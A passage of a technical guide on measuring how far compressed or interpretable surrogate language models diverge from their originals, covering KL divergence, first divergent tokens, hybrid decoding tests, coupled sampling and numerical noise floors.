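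*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) used 64 tokens to estimate the divergence. Using the full vocabulary typically raised the estimate by only 0.3%. Saving the value for each position and averaging later in high precision also helps. In a test in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, a standard library function that averaged in 16-bit arithmetic returned between 0 and 58% of the true mean, depending on how many positions it processed at once.

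The average total variation is also worth reporting, because it measures more directly how often the models will choose different tokens. Felicio tested 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 language models on fixed text and counted the positions where the most likely token changed. The fraction of positions where it changed was close to the average total variation. The ratio between the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

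Mean KL divergence predicted the share of changed tokens less directly. That share was roughly proportional to the square root of mean KL, but the constant of proportionality varied fourfold across models and texts. On a set of school mathematics problems, where a few tokens accounted for much of the divergence, fewer tokens changed than on ordinary text with the same mean KL.

Felicio traces most of this variation to averaging the KL divergence before taking the square root. For both made-up surrogates, the square root of the mean KL divergence is 0.1. Taking the square root at each position before averaging gives 0.1 for the two-word surrogate and 0.003 for the lapsing one. This gap is closer to the difference in how often they depart from the original.

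Felicio's perturbations included removing layers, adding random noise to weights, and several kinds of quantization. The result may therefore extend to replacement parts, but the study did not test any.

### Outliers and sparse autoencoders

In an early experiment in 2024, an interpretability researcher tested whether a few outliers were responsible for the high average KL divergence of SAEs. The researcher spliced SAEs into GPT-2 small, one layer at a time, and measured the divergence on 2 million tokens. For comparison, the researcher replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from it as the SAE's reconstruction. On the residual stream, the SAEs caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points. The whole distribution had shifted upwards, so outliers did not explain the higher mean, although the gap varied greatly between positions.

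The comparison with random points was misleading. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the experiment and found the same gap, but it mostly disappeared when they used random changes that varied in the same directions as real activations. At layer 6, the SAEs and this more realistic noise caused nearly the same divergence, though the match was worse at some other layers. The SAE errors were therefore not unusually harmful for their size. The original gap arose because GPT-2 reacts weakly to changes in directions that its activations rarely take, which made the random points unusually harmless.

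Later work on larger models fits this explanation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, nudged activations in six models and measured the effect on later layers. A nudge along a mixture of two concepts, such as gender and wealth, had less effect than an equally large nudge along either one. In Gemma 2 9B, nudges along single concepts also had more effect than random nudges. An SAE error along a direction that the model uses can therefore do more damage than random noise of the same size.

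Neither paper retested the shape of the KL distribution. Lee and Heimersheim relied mainly on means and list this as a limitation. The evidence that SAE errors raise KL across the whole distribution therefore comes from one small model and SAEs from 2024, so a newer surrogate needs its own test.

### How the divergence varies with the original's uncertainty

Entropy measures how uncertain the original is about the next token:

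H(P) = −Σ P(x) · ln P(x)

The entropy of the original model's next-token distribution is 0 nats if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 nats if it is split evenly between two tokens. Researchers can sort positions into bands by this entropy and report each band's mean divergence and its share of the total divergence.

This breakdown matters because the same divergence has a different meaning in each band. If the divergence is 0.12 nats and the original is split evenly between two words, the surrogate might give them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. It favors one word too much, but the original often writes both. If the original is certain of the next word, the same divergence means that the surrogate writes something else 11% of the time, which the original would never do.

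Large divergences usually occur where the original is uncertain, and simple noise is enough to produce this pattern. For small changes, as Felicio explains, the KL divergence is approximately

KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ · Var_P(Δz)

where Δz is the change in each token's logit and the original's probabilities weight the variance. Suppose there are only two tokens and a replacement part always changes the gap between their logits by the same amount, δ. The variance is then p(1 − p)δ², where p is the original's probability for one of them. This is about 25 times as large when p is 0.5 as when it is 0.99. Errors of equal size at every position would therefore produce the highest divergence where the original is least certain.

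The measurements mostly show the expected pattern. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for correct answers. They selected the 10% of positions where the KL divergence between the two models was highest. If one position is drawn at random from this group and another from the rest, the base model has higher entropy at the high-divergence position about 95% of the time.

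*Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) reports an exception. Quantizing ProteinGLM, a model that generates protein sequences, caused large divergences where the original was confident. In a surrogate, this pattern would be more worrying than the usual one, because errors of equal size at every position can't explain it. The replacement parts may be missing something required for those predictions.

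Words that question a result or start a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", can fall in the high-entropy bands. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, compared full-precision reasoning models with 3-bit versions on mathematics problems. They calculated the KL divergence at each position and averaged it for each token that the 3-bit model had written. These words had the highest averages, while mathematical and formatting tokens had the lowest. The rank correlation between a position's divergence and the full-precision model's entropy was 0.92.

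These models also behaved differently. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3-bit quantization lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and raised the average reasoning length from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. On the 500 problems, the number of errors in which the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it rose from 19 to 139.

The extra "Wait"s may not have caused the failures, since the high divergence at these words may only reflect the original's uncertainty there. Averages for each word can also hide the role of context. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that "the" was among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions in another pair of models, although most occurrences of "the" had low divergence.

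### Testing whether the disagreements matter

A high divergence does not show that a choice has important consequences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for differences in behaviour by dividing each position's KL divergence by the sum of the two models' entropies and examining the highest scores. This favours positions where both models are confident but disagree. The paper's examples are formatting choices, such as whether to begin a formula or a heading, and the method did not reveal more interesting differences. A test of whether the disputed tokens matter therefore has to change them and examine the text that follows.

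The simplest version changes one token. Researchers comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B examined a refusal in which the chat model had written "you" at a position where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. They had the base model continue the text from each token. It translated the phrase in the user's request into English in 92% of continuations after the quotation mark and 71% after "you". The choice of token changed the translation rate by 21 percentage points, but most continuations translated the phrase after either token. To apply this to a surrogate, a researcher can insert each model's preferred token in turn and have the same model write many continuations from both.

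Lotfi and colleagues lowered the logits of 50 tokens that express hesitation or a change of direction at every step. This shortened the reasoning by 12–23% on average, usually without lowering accuracy, and in the 3-bit model it removed up to 58% of the errors in which the model abandoned a right answer. Penalising 50 random tokens had little effect, while penalising the 50 tokens with the lowest divergence lengthened the reasoning by up to 41% and lowered accuracy.

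The penalty shows that the quantized models wrote too many of these words, but it is weaker evidence that high-divergence positions matter. The researchers chose the 50 tokens by meaning and left out some high-divergence words, such as "so". The low-divergence tokens were mostly mathematical symbols that any solution needs, so penalising them would probably harm the original model too.

A more direct test lets one model choose only at the disputed positions. For a surrogate, it works like this:

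1. Both models read the same prefix and calculate their next-token probabilities.
2. If the divergence is above a chosen threshold, the original supplies the next token. Otherwise the surrogate does.
3. Both models add that token to their prefix, and the process repeats until the text ends.
4. The researcher scores these hybrid texts alongside texts that each model wrote alone.

The result is easiest to read as a recovery rate:

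recovery = (hybrid score − surrogate score) / (original score − surrogate score)

A recovery of 100% means that the hybrid scores as well as the original. If both models sample at temperature 1, the chain rule also gives how much closer the hybrid's distribution over texts is to the original's than the surrogate's is. On text from the original, the hybrid has no divergence at positions where the original supplies the token, so only the other positions contribute to the sum. If the surrogate's divergence totals 10 nats and 80% of it comes from positions above the threshold, the hybrid's sequence-level divergence is 2 nats. The hybrid's divergence would be 0 for the lapsing surrogate, while a threshold above 0.01 nats would leave the divergence unchanged for the two-word surrogate.

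Meng and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained with RL. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for the version trained with SimpleRL and at more than 83% for the version trained with DAPO. The table gives results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The count of changed tokens excludes cases where the second model supplied the same token the first would have written.

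| Model that writes by default | Model that chooses at disagreements | Changed tokens per answer | Accuracy of the default model | Accuracy of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

As the base model wrote, replacing a few dozen of its tokens with the SimpleRL model's choices was enough to produce the SimpleRL model's full gain in accuracy. Making a similar number of replacements in the other direction removed the gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more replacements, so no single token was responsible.

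Zhang and colleagues added controls in an October 2026 experiment. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and an RL-trained version of it on 120 AIME problems, with 16 answers per problem. Their hybrid needs no threshold, because it takes the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ and samples from the base model everywhere else.

| How the answer is written | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
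| Base model, with "Alright" forced as the first word | 13.2% |
| As above, with the base model's own top token at later disagreements | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the RL model's top token at all disagreements | 18.4% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% |

The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the RL model and recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 77–109%. Every hybrid answer began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, and that word alone recovered 35% of the gain. The later replacements raised accuracy by a further 5.2 percentage points.

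Taking any model's top token removes the randomness of sampling, which might improve accuracy by itself. The third row of the table shows the effect of using the base model's own top tokens at the same kind of position. This gave only 1.5 of those 5.2 points, so most of the later benefit came from the RL model's particular choices.

The replacements also changed text that the RL model did not write. The base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the RL model's averaged 6,504. The hybrid's answers were almost as long as the RL model's, at 6,217 tokens, because every token taken from the RL model became part of the prefix for the tokens after it.

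In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model never solved, 75% of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2% were conspicuous opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait". When the researchers inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. A list of the words with the highest average divergence is therefore useful for choosing what to test, but the test is still necessary.

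The hybrid nearly matched the RL model's average accuracy, as its high recovery rate shows, but not its distribution over texts. Across 16 answers to a problem, the hybrid produced 9.7 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the RL model and 15.6 for the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, while the RL model solved 61.4%.

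The method can be used unchanged on an interpretable surrogate, but the finding that a few tokens matter most may not hold there. RL training left most of the base model's predictions almost unchanged, whereas Meng and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers spread the divergence over many more positions. The early SAE experiment suggests that replacement parts may do the same. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that researchers have not adequately measured how reconstruction errors affect generated text, and this test would be one way to do so.

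A test on a surrogate also needs a control for the number of tokens changed, since any surrogate's output becomes the original's if the original supplies enough of the tokens. The control should let the original choose tokens at positions with lower divergence until it has changed as many as in the test. Matching only the number of positions would usually change fewer tokens, because the models usually agree where divergence is low.

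If the control recovers as much as the main test, the high-divergence positions are not especially important. If neither recovers much, the damage may come from many small differences. Lowering the threshold in steps will then show how many positions the original model must take over before the behaviour returns.

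## Comparing continuations of the same prompt

A direct way to test generated text is to have the original and the surrogate continue the same prompts, then find the first token where each pair of texts differs. This requires no human judge or answer key. But the texts can diverge at a harmless choice of words, and rounding errors can make even the original produce different text when it is rerun on the same prompt. The results should therefore be compared with a noise floor.

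### Running the comparison

1. Choose prompts that resemble the intended use of the surrogate, and format them identically for both models.
2. Fix the maximum length and the decoding method. Greedy decoding is the simplest choice because each model then has only one continuation per prompt.
3. Generate from both models, with the surrogate's replacement parts active at every step. Use the same hardware, number format and batch size, which is the number of texts the hardware processes together.
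4. For each prompt, record the first position at which the texts differ, or note that they matched up to the limit. If one text ends early, that counts as a difference, because the end-of-text marker is a token.
5. Compare the original with itself in the same way to obtain the noise floor.

The average position of the first difference depends on the length limit. Suppose a surrogate has a 1.9% chance of departing from the original at each token. Without a limit, the first difference is at about token 53 on average. With a limit of 32 tokens, 54% of the pairs still match at the end, and recording their position as 32 lowers the average to about 24. A clearer measure is the share of pairs that still match after, for example, 10, 30, 100 and 300 tokens.

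### The first divergent token and the share of divergent tokens

Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent Token Metrics*, defined two measures for comparing a compressed language model with its original. Let y be the original's greedy continuation of a prompt, with T tokens, and let ŷ_t be the surrogate's most probable token after the prompt and the original's tokens before position t. Then

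first divergent token = the smallest t for which ŷ_t ≠ y_t

share of divergent tokens = (number of positions where ŷ_t ≠ y_t) / T

Deiseroth and colleagues report the first measure as the number of matching tokens before the texts differ, and the second as the number of corrections needed to keep the surrogate on the original's text.

Both measures require only one teacher-forced pass of the surrogate over the original's text. The first divergent token in this pass is the same as in a free rollout, because up to that token the surrogate would have generated the same text as the original, so its prefix is the same in both procedures.

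Once two free rollouts disagree on a token, their prefixes differ, as they do after "Queens" and "New" in the Feynman sentence. The teacher-forced pass always uses the original's text as the prefix, so it may not show how far the surrogate's own text would stray. It can also count later disagreements at prefixes the surrogate's own text would never reach. The share of divergent tokens therefore describes how the surrogate responds to the original's prefixes, not how much two free rollouts differ.

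Rounding can break the equivalence when the top tokens are nearly tied, because a single pass over a text and token-by-token generation may give slightly different probabilities. Researchers can check for this by running the original model over its own greedy text and counting the positions where its top token differs from the one it generated.

### Why equal perplexity allows total disagreement

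Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so two models with equal loss on a text also have equal perplexity. Deiseroth and colleagues prove that models with almost equal perplexity can still disagree at every token under greedy decoding. They construct such a pair from the logits:

1. At every position, let the original's two highest logits differ by less than a small number δ.
2. Give the surrogate the same logits, but add δ to the second-highest. That token now ranks first, so the models disagree everywhere.
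3. Raising one logit by δ changes the log-probability of any token by at most δ. The average loss therefore changes by at most δ, and perplexity by at most a factor of e^δ.

With δ = 0.001, the perplexities differ by at most 0.1%, while the share of divergent tokens is 100%.

Deiseroth and colleagues present this as a failure of perplexity, but the example also shows a weakness of greedy matching. The two models assign almost identical probabilities at every position, so the difference would be very small for anyone sampling from them.

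Real text also contains far fewer near-ties than the construction. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured the gap between the top two logits at 32,640 positions in a small Qwen2.5 model. The gap was below 0.05 at 4.3% of positions and below 0.5 at 32%. A replacement part that changed the gap by less than 0.05 could therefore reverse the top two tokens at no more than 4.3% of these positions, but a change of 0.5 could reverse them at up to 32%.

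Perplexity on the original's own greedy text says more about disagreements. A token with a probability above one half must be the model's top choice. Wherever the surrogate disagrees, it has therefore given the original's token a probability of at most one half, which costs at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. From this, Deiseroth and colleagues derive an upper limit:

number of disagreements ≤ total loss on the original's greedy text / ln 2

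If the surrogate's loss averages 0.1 nats over 100 tokens, it disagrees at no more than 14 positions. A high loss doesn't imply any minimum number of disagreements, because a model that spreads its probability over many tokens can have a high loss on its own greedy text, even though it never disagrees with itself.

In experiments on compressed Llama 2 models, small increases in loss came with early divergence between continuations. The loss increases in this table are calculated from the reported perplexities.

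| Compressed model | Loss increase (nats) | Average number of matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, weights stored in 8 bits | 0.006 | 36.1 |
| 7B, weights stored in 4 bits | 0.035 | 11.1 |
| 13B, about 60% of weights removed | 0.25 | 7.9 |
| 13B, about 75% of weights removed | 0.51 | 5.5 |

The 8-bit model's average benchmark score was 50.81, compared with 50.79 for the original, but its greedy outputs matched the original's for only 36 tokens on average. Two other partly quantized models had nearly the same perplexity, 5.490 and 5.489, but matched the original for 54 and 72 tokens.

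Delisle and Tan spliced single SAEs into nine models, which raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats, between the second and third rows. If the same pattern held for these models, their greedy texts would match the originals' for about 8 to 11 tokens. This estimate is rough, because the pruned models had further training and SAE errors may affect different tokens.

### From a disagreement rate to a first divergence

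*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* gives enough detail to work through an example. When the compressed copy of Qwen3-8B read the original's greedy answers to 15 prompts, its top token differed at 124 of 6,531 positions. Suppose every token had the same, independent chance of a disagreement:

p = 124 / 6,531 = 0.019

If the models agree at 98.1% of positions and each position is independent with the same chance of agreement, the chance that the first k tokens all match is 0.981^k. The first disagreement would come at about token 53 on average, and half of the pairs would diverge within about 37 tokens. Only about one 512-token answer in 18,000 would match throughout.

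However, the disagreements were not spread evenly over the prompts:

| Prompt | Tokens | Disagreements | Tokens per disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie recipe | 268 | 1 | 268 |
| Code for a binary search tree | 512 | 4 | 128 |
| Wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle | 512 | 9 | 57 |
| Essay on themes of isolation | 512 | 12 | 43 |
| Car engine explained to a child | 364 | 13 | 28 |
| Explanation of mRNA vaccines | 512 | 20 | 26 |

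Across the 15 prompts, the counts have more than twice the variance that independent disagreements at a single rate would produce. If each prompt instead had its own constant rate, the first disagreement would come, on average, after about 80 tokens rather than 53. The estimate of 80 is uncertain because two prompts had only one disagreement each.

Disagreements cluster by prompt partly because some tasks allow more freedom in wording than others. At most points in a program, few next tokens are acceptable, while an explanation for a child can take many forms. Disagreements can also cluster within a text, because if the surrogate would have phrased a clause differently, its top token may differ at several positions in a row. If each such change of phrasing produced three disagreements, the 124 disagreements would come from about 41 places, roughly one every 158 tokens, and the first divergence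 would come later than the simple calculation predicts.

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* reports that the quantized model and the original disagreed about equally often early and late in the answers, and concludes that quantization errors do not compound. But the test was teacher-forced on the original's text, so it can't show whether errors compound when the quantized model generates its own text.

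The best surrogate of Hu and colleagues has a 9.2% disagreement rate, so by the same arithmetic its first divergence comes after about 11 tokens. Its long answers were still coherent, so an early divergence doesn't mean that the rest of the text is poor.

### A test on interpretable replacement layers

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, compared continuations for several kinds of interpretable replacement layer. Their own design, the Mixture of Decoders, replaces an MLP sublayer with

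y ≈ Σ a_n · W_nᵀ z

where z is a vector of ordinary hidden units and each W_n is a different linear map. There are tens of thousands of maps, but only a few of the weights a_n are nonzero for any token. The researchers hope that each map specialises in a recognisable kind of text. A transcoder, by contrast, makes the hidden units themselves sparse, so its output combines only a few fixed directions.

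The Mixture of Decoders paper compares continuations of 512 prompts, each the first four words of a passage of web text. The model generated 32 tokens from each prompt, first in its original form and then with one MLP replaced. The paper reports the percentage of continuations that were still identical after each number of tokens. The test used Pythia-410M and the smallest GPT-2 model, with a transcoder, a skip transcoder and an SAE as baselines. In both models, the Mixture of Decoders matched the original's continuations far more often than the baselines did.

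Oldfield and colleagues print the opening words of Pythia's continuations of the first eight prompts. The Mixture of Decoders reproduced seven of these openings, the transcoder three, the skip transcoder fewer than three, and the SAE none. Eight prompts are too few to estimate rates, but the Mixture of Decoders also preserved next-token loss better than either kind of transcoder at every sparsity level tested. It had about as many parameters as the transcoder, so its advantage did not come from greater size.

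This is an easier test than a complete surrogate would face. The surrogate replaced only one MLP, the continuations were short, and the prompts came from the same web-text dataset as the training data. A surrogate that replaces every MLP should diverge from the original sooner, since each replacement adds errors.

Few researchers have published a comparable test for other interpretable surrogates. Bushnaq and colleagues did not count matches between their generated samples, and Hu and colleagues did not look for the point where paired answers first diverge. *DifFRACT* compares paired outputs, but they are images, so there is no first divergent token.

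### Sampling with shared random numbers

Comparing greedy outputs tests only one continuation per prompt, and people often sample from language models instead. Exact matching works poorly on independent samples, because even identical models soon produce different tokens.

Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, address this by giving both models the same random numbers. A common way to do so is the Gumbel-max method:

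1. For every token x in the vocabulary, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculate g(x) = −ln(−ln u).
2. Let the original choose the token with the highest value of ln P(x) + g(x). It chooses each token with exactly probability P(x).
3. Let the surrogate choose the token with the highest value of ln Q(x) + g(x), using the same g(x).
4. Draw new values of g(x) for the next position and repeat.

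Each model still samples from its own distribution, and only the pairing of the samples changes. If the models' probabilities are identical, they always sample the same token.

At the Feynman position, the Gumbel-max method makes the draws match 97.9% of the time, compared with 98% for a maximal coupling and about 45% for independent draws. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) discusses maximal coupling and shared random numbers as established ways to pair samples. Unlike maximal coupling, the Gumbel-max method lets each model generate without access to the other's probabilities. It can produce more mismatches, but the chance of one at a given position is never more than twice the minimum.

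In practice, running both models with the same random seed may be enough. Benz and colleagues report that PyTorch's default sampler works this way. But both runs must use the random numbers in the same order. If one text in a batch ends early and the software stops drawing numbers for it, every later text could receive different numbers. Running the original twice with the same seed and batch settings checks basic repeatability, but storing the noise separately for each prompt and position is safer. Adding the stored noise to the surrogate's log-probabilities then lets a teacher-forced pass find the first divergence in sampled text too.

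Shared random numbers also make differences in average score easier to measure. Suppose both models answer a question correctly 80% of the time. With independent samples, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 per pair of samples. If sharing random numbers reduces the share of pairs in which exactly one model is correct to 5%, the variance is 0.05. The same precision then takes about one-sixth as many samples.

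Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples in experiments on three benchmarks. They prove that the variance falls for sufficiently similar models that give one-token answers, and they expect it to fall for quantized or fine-tuned versions of the same model. A close surrogate should benefit similarly, but the benefit would probably be smaller for a surrogate whose text diverges from the original model's after a few tokens.

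Using the same random numbers to generate two models' answers does not change either model's expected score, but it can change how often one model's answer beats the other's. Benz and colleagues show that this can change the ranking of three or more models. Researchers who report win rates should therefore say whether the models shared random numbers.

### Acceptance rates

The expected acceptance rate measures how often paired samples could agree. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* defines it as the average over positions of

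Σ min( P(x), Q(x) )

This sum equals 1 minus the total variation at that position. In speculative decoding, it is the probability that the original accepts a token the surrogate drafted. To save storage, the calculation uses only the original's ten most probable tokens, which usually hold nearly all the probability.

At an acceptance rate of 0.99, the two models sample the same token 99% of the time under a maximal coupling and at least 98% of the time with shared Gumbel noise. If the acceptance rate were 0.99 at every position, texts sampled with shared noise would diverge after about 50 to 100 tokens on average.

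The acceptance rate can show differences that don't appear in benchmark scores. One 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B kept 99.9% of the original's average benchmark accuracy, but its acceptance rate was 0.954, so even the best token-by-token pairing would produce about 46 mismatches per 1,000 tokens. This evidence comes from quantization, but the formula applies to any surrogate that uses the original's vocabulary.

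### The noise floor

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition. But it calculates 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010, because it rounds 1,008 up.

*LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many arrive together, and that GPU programs choose the order of additions partly by batch size. The same prompt can therefore receive slightly different logits at different times. Thinking Machines notes that running an identical batch again normally gives the same results. After its researchers made the order of additions independent of batch size, 1,000 runs of the same prompt all produced the same text, compared with 80 different texts before.

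To measure how batching affects individual tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the small Qwen2.5 model on the same sequences alone and in batches of 32, and counted how often the top token changed.

| Number format | Changed tokens out of 32,640 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0 | 0% |
| float16 | 45 | 0.14% |
| bfloat16 | 320 | 0.98% |

Repeating the run without changing the batch size produced no changes. In another float16 run, 62 tokens changed, all at positions where the top two logits differed by less than 0.05.

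The bfloat16 rate is about half the 1.9% disagreement rate of the compressed Qwen3-8B. Subtracting one rate from the other would not be valid, because the models and texts differ. But if an original and its surrogate run with different batch sizes, rounding could account for a substantial part of their apparent disagreement.

The noise floor also depends on sequence length. With 512-token sequences in bfloat16, an instruction-tuned version of the model gave identical logit gaps at every batch size tested. With 384-token sequences, batch sizes of 8 and 16 changed more than half of the gaps. Researchers should therefore measure the noise floor at the sequence lengths and batch sizes used in the surrogate test.

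Changing the number format can have a larger effect. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, generated up to 256 tokens from the same models in bfloat16 and float16. Across six models, the texts differed for 49–100% of prompts. For models outside the Qwen family, the median first difference among diverging pairs came after 34 to 50 tokens. This is about as early as the estimated 53 tokens for the compressed Qwen3-8B, even though only the number format differed.

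Near-ties between the top two tokens were the main cause of divergence. For 30 of 59 diverging mathematics prompts, the gap between the top two logits at the first difference was exactly zero. The median gap at comparison positions in texts that agreed was 5.9. Using 32-bit arithmetic for both runs removed all the differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* likewise found that changing the computing setup for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model altered more than 90% of answers in bfloat16 but only 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

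Researchers can find the cause of a noise floor by changing one setting at a time. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) separates two sources of noise this way. It first changes the type of GPU while keeping the random seed fixed, then changes the seed while keeping the GPU fixed. The seed should have no effect under greedy decoding, so any difference in the second comparison comes from batching and scheduling.

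Two noise floors are useful for judging a surrogate. Rerunning the original model with identical settings shows whether the software is repeatable, and should produce no differences. Running the original in another number format shows how early texts diverge after a very small numerical change. If the surrogate's texts diverge from the original's no earlier than that, the test can't distinguish the surrogate's errors from rounding. If they diverge much earlier, rounding alone doesn't explain the differences, but they may still be harmless.

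It also helps to record the gap between the original's top two logits at each first divergence. If the gap is near zero, almost any change could have altered the choice. With a gap of 5, the original gives its top token about 150 times the probability of the next one, so a surrogate that chooses differently has made a much larger error.

### What exact matching misses

Exact matching counts a paraphrase as a failure, just like a wrong answer or nonsense. In one example from Oldfield and colleagues, the original model continued a prompt with "the Department of Homeland Security has been tasked", and the Mixture of Decoders broke the match by adding "(DHS)" after the department's name. In another, the transcoder produced "British Columbia takes in the world" where the original model had described the sale of oil and gas reserves. Both count as one divergence, although the second is much worse.

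Results can match much more often than text does. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B in two number formats on programming problems. The complete texts matched for 26.2% of the problems, but the programs had the same outcome, pass or fail, for 97.6%. The model solved about half of the problems, so the agreement was not simply due to failing them all. On mathematics problems, TinyLlama's texts matched for 41% of prompts and its final answers for 58%.

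Paired results can also reveal changes that don't appear in the average. On 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 27% in one format and 28% in the other, but 19 answers changed between right and wrong: 9 were right only in the first format and 10 only in the second.

After finding the first divergence, a researcher can read the text around it and record whether the two texts differ in wording, facts or the steps of an argument. If each text has a clear result, such as a final answer or a program that passes or fails its tests, the researcher can compare the results for each pair. Researchers can instead test unpaired samples to see whether the models produce the same range of texts, since these tests don't require any two texts to match.

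## Estimating the distance between whole output distributions

Two models' sampled texts can differ on every prompt even if the models have the same output distribution. Researchers therefore sample many texts from each model and estimate the distance between the two distributions. For a surrogate, they can estimate KL divergence and total variation over whole texts directly, because both models assign a probability to any text. Methods that use only the sampled texts are less exact, but they let researchers decide which differences matter.

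### Two estimates of sequence-level KL divergence

Nobody can list every possible text, so any estimate has to rely on samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compare two ways to use them. For the forward divergence, both start with texts sampled from the original. The simpler one calculates a log ratio for each text and averages the results:

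log ratio = ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The other calculates the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position of the same texts, adds up the values within each text, and then averages:

summed divergence = Σ_t KL( P(· | x_<t) ‖ Q(· | x_<t) )

By the chain rule, both estimates are correct on average. The log ratio can be negative for a single text, as can its average over a small sample, but the summed divergence is never negative. Computing the summed divergence takes little extra work, since both models already produce the full next-token distributions.

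The two-word surrogate picks one of two equally suitable words 57% of the time instead of 50%. For texts of two tokens, the true divergence is 0.020 nats. The log ratio for a single text from the original is −0.262 if the more likely word under the surrogate appears twice, 0.020 if it appears once, and 0.302 if it doesn't appear. A single text therefore gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.20, ten times the true divergence. Summing the per-token divergences gives 0.020 for every text.

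Amini and colleagues state as a theorem that the summed divergence never has the higher variance. The "So" and "Wait" example contradicts this:

| | Two-word surrogate | "So" and "Wait" surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| True divergence over two tokens (nats) | 0.020 | 0.089 |
| Standard deviation of the log ratio | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Standard deviation of the summed divergence | 0 | 0.17 |

In that example, the surrogate writes "Wait" too often and then "let" too rarely. For the text "Wait let", the log ratios of the two tokens are −2.30 and +2.20, which nearly cancel. Per-token divergences can't cancel, so any text that begins with "Wait" has a summed divergence of 1.83 nats, compared with 0.07 for all other texts. The proof treats tokens at different positions as if they came from separate texts, which leaves out this kind of cancellation.

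The summed divergence still varied less in an experiment by Amini and colleagues. They compared a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews with the same model before that training, using 512 prompts. Both methods gave an estimate of 6.76 nats. With one text per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the log ratio and 0.11 for the summed divergence, so the log ratio would need about twice as many texts for the same precision. A researcher with a surrogate can calculate both from the same samples and see which varies less.

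A third method, popular in reinforcement learning, adds Q(x)/P(x) − 1 to each log ratio. The added term averages zero and ensures that no value is negative. In the same experiment, this method gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, because Q(x)/P(x) becomes very large for the occasional text that is much more probable under Q than under P.

As with the lapsing surrogate, no method can account for large differences that the sample misses, and the error bar doesn't show them.

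### Direction, length and truncated sampling

For the reverse divergence, the texts are sampled from the surrogate, and P and Q swap places in both formulas. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, explain that the reverse divergence is difficult to estimate when the target is human writing, because the probability of a human text is unknown. Researchers who study surrogates can estimate the divergence in both directions.

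The texts will vary in length, and both estimates should count the end-of-text marker as a token. Suppose that after a complete answer the original stops half the time and the surrogate a quarter of the time. That position contributes 0.144 nats, which the estimates miss if the software strips the marker before scoring. A text that reaches the length limit without ending should not receive a marker. The estimate then covers only the tokens up to the limit, and the divergence over complete texts may be higher.

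Truncated sampling causes a different problem, because it can make the divergence between two similar models infinite. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.95. Both give every other token a probability of zero. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24, and the surrogate gives them 0.50, 0.24 and 0.26. Without truncation, the divergence is only 0.0016 nats. But under top-k sampling with k = 2, each model can write a token that the other can't, so the divergence is infinite in both directions. Pimentel and colleagues suggest this is too harsh a penalty for an otherwise good model.

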